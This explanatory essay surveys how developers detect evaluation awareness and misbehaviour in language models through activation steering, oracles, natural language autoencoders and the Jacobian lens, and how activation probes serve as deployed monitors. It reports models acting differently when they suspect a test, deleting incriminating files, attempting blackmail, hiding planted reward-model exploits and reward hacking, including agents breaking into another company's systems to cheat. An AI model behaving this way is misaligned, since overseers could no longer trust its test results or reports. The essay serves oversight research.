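Auditors can't assume that a language model will behave the same way in a test as in real use. Before release, developers put a model in invented situations that give it a chance to do harm, such as blackmailing an engineer or deleting evidence, and count how often it does. Recent models often write that the situation looks like a test. If a model behaves well partly because it represents the situation as a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it will do in real use.

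Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to evaluation awareness (Fortune, 2025). A model has evaluation awareness if it represents that somebody is testing it, whether or not it says so. Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage that Simon Willison quotes from the company's report on the model. The model had often stated that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised tests without saying so.

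Counting how often a model mentions being evaluated can miss much of its evaluation awareness. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, more often in situations that resembled evaluations. They then resampled the models' written reasoning until they detected no mention of being evaluated. The gap in type-hint use between evaluation-like and other situations was still 7.0% in their main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. Although the researchers had trained the models to behave this way, the result shows that a model can stop mentioning a test and still act differently in it.

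### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an early attempt to find out whether evaluation awareness was improving a model's results. The auditors used sparse autoencoder features to compare copies of the model saved at different points in training. Four features that had become more active on tests for misbehaviour seemed relevant, including "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". They found six more by other means, such as checking which features were active when the model wrote that it was being tested.

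Four more vectors came from pairs of short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as an AI being tested through a simulated conversation, and the second as an AI having a conversation. The vector was the difference between the activations on the final tokens. The auditors then steered the model away from each of the 14 vectors in turn, at every token, and repeated the tests.

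| Test | Stated that it was a test | Harmful actions, normally | Harmful actions, with a vector suppressed | Harmful actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the invented temptations, suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Harmful actions became more common for only some of the vectors, and their rate mostly stayed at 5% or below. Suppressing ten random features of the same size reduced the mentions less and produced no harmful actions, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the increase. This control is weaker for the four vectors from prompt pairs, because Anthropic didn't give them the same length as the features.

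In one case, the model had been sharing a company's techniques with students, and emails revealed that a scan might soon expose this. Normally the model refused to delete the incriminating files, and its answer didn't mention a test. When the "testing" vector, one of those four, was suppressed, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. The model may therefore have originally refused partly because it was aware of being tested, even though it didn't say so. But under steering it didn't reason about the deletion in writing, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have made it reason worse.

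The vectors may also represent more than tests, so a model that no longer represents anything as suspicious might be easier to mislead in real situations too. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" vector made the model more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but no more willing to pursue harmful goals of its own. For example, it kept a mine at full production after learning that the runoff was poisoning villagers. Without steering, it had called the scenario a test and refused to take part.

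Anthropic found other evidence of unstated awareness without using any vectors. It exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4 by calculating new logits for each token:

new logits = logits of 4.5 + α (logits of 4.5 − logits of 4).

With α = 1, the exaggerated model said more often, and earlier in its answers, that a scenario was a test. It did so in a case where Sonnet 4.5 itself had not. The tendency was therefore already present in Sonnet 4.5's output probabilities.

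The auditors collected 1,000 answers from an earlier copy of the model to see whether the features matter when nobody steers it. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features predicted which were harmful only slightly better than chance. Suppression had a larger effect on this copy than on the final model. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explains part of the improvement during training, and that the model also improved in other ways. That seems fair, but misbehaviour in real use could exceed the rates measured under suppression, because steering may have left some awareness in place.

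### Activation oracles

The auditors of Sonnet 4.5 had to suspect evaluation awareness before they could look for vectors that represent it. Some newer tools describe an activation in words and so don't require a list of concepts. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and the method adds an activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each one:

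h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The method rescales v to the same length as h before adding it to h. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the method adds (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9). Activations from different layers therefore enter the oracle at a similar strength.

The group trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions given to the model, such as what tone it should use. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. This last task needs no labels, so any text can be used to make examples.

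The group then tested the oracles on models with secrets. The oracles had not been trained on activations from any of these models. In one test, 20 models gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to write it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. When models followed hidden instructions in code, the figures were 59% and 52%. But for one of the three kinds of secret, auditors did better without looking inside the model, by getting it to complete a sentence such as "The secret is".

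An oracle may also succeed by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that this makes oracles hard to evaluate, since anyone could get the same answer by reading the text. Karvonen and colleagues checked for this by training models on facts about 100 fictional people and then giving them only a name. When asked for facts such as the person's favourite food or sport, the oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles recover some information that isn't in the text, but they miss most of it.

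An auditor also can't easily tell which answers to trust. The group never trained the oracles to express uncertainty, so they give an answer even when they have little evidence. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. If an auditor asks whether a model represents its situation as a test, "yes" sounds plausible whatever the activation contains.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, pairs two language models. A verbaliser turns one activation into a few short passages of text, called an explanation. A reconstructor receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training works as follows:

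1. Run the model under study on a large body of text and record activations from one layer, typically about two thirds of the way through. Scale each activation to length 1.
2. Start the verbaliser and the reconstructor as copies of that model. To give them a first idea of the task, have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read pieces of text and describe what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. Train the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.
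3. Give the verbaliser new activations and let it write explanations.
4. Let the reconstructor turn each explanation into an activation ẑ, and measure the squared distance ‖z − ẑ‖² from the original z.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce this error. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write explanations with a low error, with a penalty that keeps its writing from drifting too far.
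6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new activations.

The group measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖z − ẑ‖²) / (average of ‖z − z̄‖²),

where z̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from z̄ and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The scores were around 0.3 to 0.4 after step 2 and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

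A high score doesn't mean the explanation is true, because nothing in the training checks its claims. The two models could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs without step 2, the text became garbled while the score rose. The finished versions showed little sign of a code, since paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly.

False details are a more serious problem in practice. If a text is about a Korean dynasty and the reconstructor produces almost the same activation whichever king the explanation names, the verbaliser is barely penalised for naming the wrong one. In one explanation of a poem about a rabbit, the verbaliser quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. Removing a true claim from an explanation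 usually harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more often true. They could establish this only for claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model is planning or what it treats as true may be less reliable. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might infer something that the original model never represented. It also first learned the task from another model's guesses about what a language model might be thinking.

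These tools can be wrong in different ways. When the same group trained its own activation oracles, rewording a question changed their scores by up to 10%. One oracle answered a question about a case involving electronic locks with a false explanation about memorable brand names. The group found such false explanations harder to recognise than those from the autoencoders, because the oracle could fit its explanation to the question.

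### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model in February 2026. In one case, an early version answered an English message in Russian. The autoencoders' explanations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" in the message, and the model still answered in Russian when the auditors replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The auditors suspected that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language, and they later found such examples. The discovery is good confirmation because the explanations had led to a correct prediction about something outside the model.

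In another case, the auditors gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how features influence an output, supported this. Some explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The auditors therefore thought the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

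The Substack article *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* argues that an explanation can mention an influence without showing whether it changed the outcome. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an influence mattered by editing the explanation, rebuilding the activation from both versions and steering the model with the difference. In one prompt, the user asked for an odd number, but the instructions said that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the group changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of a single token and steered with the resulting difference, odd numbers became more common than when they steered with a random vector. The edit didn't name an odd number, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word in the explanation. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and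 the group couldn't reliably reproduce it through the public version of the model.

The group mainly wanted to find out how often the model recognised tests without mentioning it. They used seven alignment tests and nine capability tests, and chose 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript. Another model then checked the explanation for each token, and the transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one explanation referred to an evaluation.

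By this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 tests. In seven of those ten, it never stated this awareness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports unstated awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, the explanations indicated awareness on 26% of problems. In real conversations on Claude's website, the figure was below 1%.

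Counting a transcript because of a single explanation makes false alarms more likely. If one explanation in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5% of transcripts would count as showing awareness. The low figure for real conversations suggests that false alarms don't explain the whole result. But the group also counted explanations such as "Consistent with swebench task format", and a model might represent the format of a familiar set of problems without representing that somebody is testing it.

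The method can also miss awareness of being tested. In a blackmail scenario, the only test in which the model stated its suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, the explanations detected awareness less often than the model stated it. This was partly because the 50 random tokens often missed the relevant passage, but even explanations of tokens next to a statement about being tested didn't mention it. Because this test had the most evidence from the model's own words, the failure is a reason to be cautious about the other figures.

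The group checked the measure in three ways. First, they compared it between tests and real use. Second, they steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, which raised or lowered the measure in all six tests they tried. However, they added the steering vector at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads, so the verbaliser might have described the added vector whatever the model did with it, much as Alam's probe had to respond to its own direction.

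The third check is more convincing because it changed only the prompts. Claude rewrote questions from 11 tests to look more like real requests. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The measure stayed the same or fell in every test, although several differences were small enough to be chance. The measure could still have reflected the format of an exam question. The group claims only that the measure moves in the right direction, not that a value of 20% means the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test.

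Anthropic also suppressed evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, as it had in Sonnet 4.5. According to findings that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from its operator, and other tests changed little. This may mean that the model would cooperate more often in real use than its test results suggest, or that it uses the same representation to recognise real misuse, in which case the representation would still protect users after release. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right.

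### Auditing a model with a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried their method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which researchers had planted a motive. Its training included documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and hide that it was doing so.

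An AI agent then had to find the motive behind the odd habits. According to Anthropic, agents that had a natural language autoencoder but no access to the planted documents succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent noticed chocolate in a recipe and found an explanation that described this as a known bias of reward models.

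The autoencoder's training data contained none of the planted documents, so the explanations can't have come from there. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model and could draw on what that model had learned. An explanation may therefore reflect knowledge stored in the verbaliser's weights instead of the activation it received. Starting from a copy isn't unfair, since auditors of a real model could also do so.

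The choice of layer also mattered. The output of an autoencoder placed just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while the output of one placed two thirds of the way through often mentioned individual habits but not reward models. The researchers knew from earlier work which layer to try, but auditors of a new model wouldn't. They had also changed the grading rules after finding that the old ones gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. The change seems reasonable, but it probably helped the agents that had autoencoders.

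The autoencoder's advantage over other methods depended on what else the agent could use. When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, a simple search often found the fictional study almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help. Autoencoders also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits agents found. They seem most useful for suggesting a motive for strange behaviour when an auditor can't find its source in the training data.

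### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), an article from July, introduced a tool that lists single words instead of writing explanations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the method, called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to an activation z would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averages this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

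J = average of ∂z_final / ∂z.

This is a matrix of derivatives, closely related to the sensitivities in TCAV. The lens then applies the model's usual output step, in which a matrix W turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

lens(z) = softmax(W · norm(Jz)),

where norm is the scaling that the model normally applies before W. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging over many prompts removes effects that are specific to one context.

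The lens's top words can reveal steps that don't appear in the output. When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared among these words in later layers and "seven" in still later ones.

Each word has its own vector, a row of WJ, so researchers can swap one concept for another. They measure how much of the two words' vectors an activation contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest unchanged. An activation with 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby" would end up with 1 unit of "Soccer" and 5 of "Rugby". In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer", but after the swap it answered "Rugby".

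Across 14 categories, such as animals and countries, swapping lens vectors put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. The researchers also took concept vectors obtained in another way and split each into two parts. The first part, built from 16 lens vectors, accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the second part, scaled to the same size, succeeded in 5%.

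These results are partly built into the method, because the lens vector for "Rugby" is by definition a direction that tends to make the model write "Rugby". The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes a more convincing test. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" while the model was working out how many legs the animal has, its answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. These answers don't contain the swapped word, so later layers must have used the new concept.

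The lens also provided a separate check on evaluation awareness. While Sonnet 4.5 was reading the emails in a blackmail scenario, the lens's output included "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. This agrees with the earlier steering results, although suppressing "fake" could again affect more than the recognition of tests. In a model trained to cheat on its tasks, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" during coding work that looked normal from outside.

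The basic lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the network. The lens may also miss anything that a model represents but couldn't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same concern about their autoencoders and give the example of a hidden trigger that a model can't describe. Outside researchers can test the lens on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one such model.

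### How the evidence enters a release decision

In the Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic recommended making audits of a model's internal representations a standard part of pre-release safety testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company uses such evidence in its decisions. Specialist teams test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and summarise their findings in a report, which a separate team then critiques. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decide which level of safeguards the model requires.

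Anthropic uses evidence from activations mainly in a separate alignment assessment, alongside behavioural tests, reviews of training data and tests by outside organisations. For Opus 4.6, this assessment found some problems, including a greater ability to hide sabotage, but Anthropic concluded that none was serious enough to affect its deployment assessment.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the same model is structured much like a safety case. One claim concerns what experience with earlier models would lead people to expect, and another concerns what the alignment assessment found. A third is that the model couldn't have undermined that assessment. The report's discussion of evaluation awareness belongs under this third claim, where it helps determine how much weight the good test results deserve.

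A model's ability to recognise tests has not prevented its release. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that the model stated this awareness far more often than earlier models did. The company had seen only modest effects on behaviour but considered the trend worth watching closely. The model's *System Card* (2026) nevertheless rates its alignment risk as very low, though higher than that of previous Sonnet models.

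This reasoning depends on how well the auditors can measure the effect of evaluation awareness on behaviour. They measure it partly by suppressing that awareness, so if the suppression is incomplete, the effect will look smaller than it is. More realistic tests, which Anthropic has also called for, would provide a check that doesn't depend on finding the right vectors.

Some verdicts also rely on comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) notes that the company had already rated the more capable Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying alignment properties. Such comparisons save work and can reveal when a new model is worse. But if both models behave better when they recognise a test, the comparison could look reassuring even though both assessments are wrong in the same way.

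## Probes in deployed language models

After releasing a model, a developer can run a probe on its activations while people use it and flag conversations that look dangerous. The system might then block an answer or send the conversation to a human reviewer. The probe has to decide about each conversation as it arrives, so it needs a fixed threshold, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee a threshold that works. The inputs can also be far longer and more varied than the probe's training data, and nearly all of them are harmless.

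Probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. They use activations that the monitored model computes anyway, so the only extra expense is running the probe itself. Kramár and colleagues note that having a second language model read every conversation might double the cost of running the service if the second model is about as capable as the first.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether probes trained only on invented conversations would work on real ones. GPT-4o wrote the training examples and rated the stakes of each from 1 to 10. The group discarded examples that GPT-4o rated 4 to 7 or was unsure how to rate. It then evaluated the probes on six other datasets, five of which came from real people. These datasets included medical records, conversations between doctors and patients, and requests to chatbots.

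The best probes on Llama-3.3-70B had an average AUROC above 0.91, roughly matching separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that were prompted or fine-tuned for the same task. Larger prompted models did better. The probes needed about a millionth of the computing power because they do far fewer multiplications. An attention probe multiplies each activation, a list of 8,192 numbers in Llama-3.3-70B, by two vectors. This takes roughly 16,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a language model with 8 billion parameters.

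At a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that probes and most of the language models they tested are unsuitable as the only monitor where a false alarm directly affects a user.

A developer with access to live conversations can improve the probe by adding labelled examples from the setting where it would run. Just 32 of these made the probe noticeably better, and with more it outperformed the best prompted language model. The invented conversations still helped when 256 of the labelled examples were available.

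The tests were easier than live use in some ways. The group left out ambiguous conversations, which a deployed monitor would have to handle, and GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data. A probe could therefore score well by reproducing the way GPT-4o labelled high stakes, although people who checked a sample mostly agreed with the labels. Single words also misled the probe. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

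### Detecting requests for cyberattacks

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described probes for a narrower task. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests closely resemble questions from people who defend computer systems, and somewhat resemble ordinary programming requests. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets built to resemble live use.

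Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, enough for several codebases. Training a probe on inputs that long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations don't fit in the processors' memory. The researchers therefore trained most of their probes on short inputs and tested them on long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long inputs by combining harmful or ordinary requests with large amounts of public code.

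The table gives percentages. In the weighted error, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because the group wanted to almost never flag ordinary users. The weighted error also covers harder tests that the table leaves out.

| Detector | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
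| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 6.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 3.5 |
| Attention probe, maximum in use | 1.9 | 44.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 21.9 |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 2.0 |

The linear probe caught most short attacks and almost no long ones, yet its weighted error was only 6.2%. Neither that figure nor the results on short inputs would have revealed the failure on its own.

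### Why the signal disappears in long inputs

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes the signal from a harmful request. If 20 tokens score 6 and the rest score 0, the average is 1.2 in a 100-token prompt and about 0.0001 in a 900,000-token prompt. Any threshold that works for the first prompt would miss the second.

An attention probe is meant to give more weight to the tokens that matter. But the weights must add up to 1, so the harmful tokens' share shrinks as other tokens are added. If each of the 20 harmful tokens gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they receive 97% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 0.3% in the long one.

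Taking a maximum removes the competition. The group's MultiMax design first passes each token's activation through a small network, which gives a new list of numbers yⱼ for token j. It then scores the token with several weight vectors v₁, v₂, …, and keeps only the highest score for each vector:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ).

Adding harmless text can't lower this score but can raise it, because every extra token is another chance for a harmless token to score highly. If one harmless token in 10 million exceeds the threshold, and tokens behave independently, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 9% chance. In the table, an attention probe switched to a maximum caught every long attack but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

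The rolling-window probe is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within every run of 10 neighbouring tokens and takes the highest of these averages:

score = maxₜ [Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ], where j runs from t − 9 to t.

Here aⱼ is the attention weight of token j and sⱼ is its score. A harmful phrase is now weighed only against its immediate neighbours, however long the prompt is. A single odd token should usually have less influence than under a plain maximum. The probe missed 3% of long attacks and falsely flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. These error rates are close to those of the probe trained on long inputs, without the 22-fold increase in training cost.

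Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The search started from an ordinary attention probe, but both designs they selected used something like the MultiMax rule. The later of the two had a weighted error of 2.5%. Choosing a better design reduced the error far more than retraining the same design 100 times from different random starting points and keeping the best result.

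*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports a weighted error of 2.5% for one version of the rolling-window probe, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet its text says that this version beats all the language models tested. The uncertainties are large enough that the ranking could change, but the probes are clearly cheaper to run, by a factor of more than 10,000.

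The rolling-window probe, which the group chose for further experiments, still missed 26% of harmful multi-turn conversations, about twice as many as Flash. It also flagged 7% of short, legitimate questions about security, such as how a well-known data breach happened. That is half of Flash's rate, but people who work in security would run into these false alarms much more often than everyone else. The probes read only what users write, so they can't catch a harmful answer to a harmless-looking request. People can also deliberately evade probes, which is a good reason to use them alongside other defences.

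### When harmful requests are rare

Even a probe with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a probe flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct.

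In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of those that the probe catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f].

Catching every harmful request would raise the share of alarms that are right only to 1.0%. Reducing false alarms matters much more. For half of the alarms to be right, the probe could flag only about 1 in 11,000 harmless requests. Measuring such a rate is difficult, because a test would need more than 100,000 harmless requests to produce about ten false alarms. The largest test set that McKenzie and colleagues used had 2,984 conversations, half of them low-stakes.

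The same arithmetic applies to language models used as monitors. If 1 short request in 10,000 were a cyberattack, about 1.3% of the rolling-window probe's alarms would be correct, compared with about 3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Neither should block users on its own at those rates. A monitor whose alarms are correct 0.9% of the time can still be useful as a first filter, because the conversations it flags are about 90 times as likely to be harmful as the average one, and it leaves only about 10,000 to examine out of a million.

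### Cascades

A cascade uses the probe as a filter and consults a language model only about the cases that the probe can't settle. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds:

- If the score is at or below the lower threshold, treat the request as harmless.
- If it is at or above the upper threshold, treat the request as an attack.
- If it is between the two, ask a language model and accept its verdict.

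Moving the thresholds further apart sends more requests to the language model and raises the cost. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, a cascade that consulted it on about 8% of requests made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. The group also reports that a cascade could beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Consulting Flash more often eventually made the results worse. This makes sense because the two detectors evidently make different mistakes, with the probe doing better on long attacks and Flash on conversations with several turns. Most differences between operating points were within the margin of error, though, so the saving in cost is better established than the gain in accuracy.

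In the base-rate example, suppose the second stage examines all 10,089 alarms and also catches 90% of harmful requests with a 1% false-alarm rate. It would keep 81 of the 90 correct alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so about 45% of the remaining alarms would be correct. This assumes the two stages' errors are independent. Harmless questions about security would probably set off false alarms in both, which would lower the real figure.

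McKenzie and colleagues also built a cascade. They sent the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged its score with the probe's. For the same performance, this often took a third to a half as much computation as using the language model alone. But half of the conversations in their test data were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between high-stakes conversations and the rest. In live traffic with 1 harmful request in 10,000, the median conversation is harmless, and this rule would send the language model conversations that don't need a second check. A live system would have to select conversations with scores much nearer the top of the ranking.

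### Asking the model to assess itself

Probes are no longer the only way to monitor every conversation with little computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the system has already stored the intermediate results of processing the conversation, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens.

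At a 1% false-alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they exclude harm that both missed. The results from live use are more persuasive because the method revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified.

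Self-assessment weakens the case for using probes to save compute, although a probe still uses less. It also provides a category and a short explanation, while a probe gives only a score. But self-assessment assumes that the model reports accurately, which is reasonable when the user is misbehaving but less so when the model is.

### Reward hacking

A model is reward hacking if it earns a high score on a task without doing what the task's designers wanted, for instance by finding the answer key. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Leon Bergen and colleagues, cites this as an unusually stark example. The group ran three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests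 for agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts.

The researchers found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference of means on simple, invented examples of code. To find out what it represents, they looked for the internet texts that activate it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests without being fast in ordinary use, and another was about a program that hid information in images so that it could cheat at its task. Neither text is an example of code, so the direction represents something broader than a programming habit. But both texts describe cheating, and a monitor has to distinguish an agent that is cheating from one that is only reading or thinking about it.

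According to Goodfire, the probes worked well outside their training data and caught cases that language models reading the agents' written reasoning had missed. They can run while an agent is working, so a developer could stop a cheating agent partway through. Frequent alarms on one task could also show that the task is impossible or badly designed, so the developer could fix it before training continues.

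The high base rate makes alarms more reliable here. If half of all attempts involve reward hacking, a probe that catches 90% of them with a 1% false-alarm rate is right in about 99% of its alarms, compared with 0.9% in the earlier example. However, Goodfire's broad description of reward hacking includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, which are very different from breaking into another company's systems. If a developer wanted alarms only for the serious cases, the base rate would be much lower.

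Goodfire has since used probes during training as well. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, a TIME article from November 2026, Booth explains that the company gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. With ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says that penalising them with a probe's signal sharply reduces the impulse to cheat, though it has tested this only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. The best measure of success is how often the models open the file. A lower probe score would be weaker evidence, because when Fuchs and colleagues trained a tower network against a stethoscope, the network still contained information about the property after the stethoscope stopped detecting it.

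### Anthropic's production monitors

Booth reports that Anthropic also uses probes as guardrails that can flag a problem before an answer reaches the user. The company's interpretability team described the state of such monitoring on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months.

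Written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, monitors that read text will miss more of it.

Monitors that Anthropic runs in production now build on tools that turn activations into text, such as the natural language autoencoders from its audits. The need for these monitors is growing, but Lindsey, one of the tools' developers, says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the company's primary line of defence. The audits had already found false details in the explanations such tools produce.

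### An alarm without an explanation

A probe used for monitoring only needs the property it detects to be decodable from the model's activations, and doesn't have to show how the model reasons. A probe can detect cyberattack requests as long as they produce a pattern in the activations that other requests don't. It would be equally accurate whether or not Gemini uses that pattern to decide what to answer.

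Kramár and colleagues chose their probe by its errors on test data and did not examine what its weight vectors represent. The rolling-window probe and AlphaEvolve's best design combine information from the tokens in different ways, but they performed too similarly for either to be called better. Their success therefore gives little reason to prefer one account of how Gemini represents cyberattacks over another.

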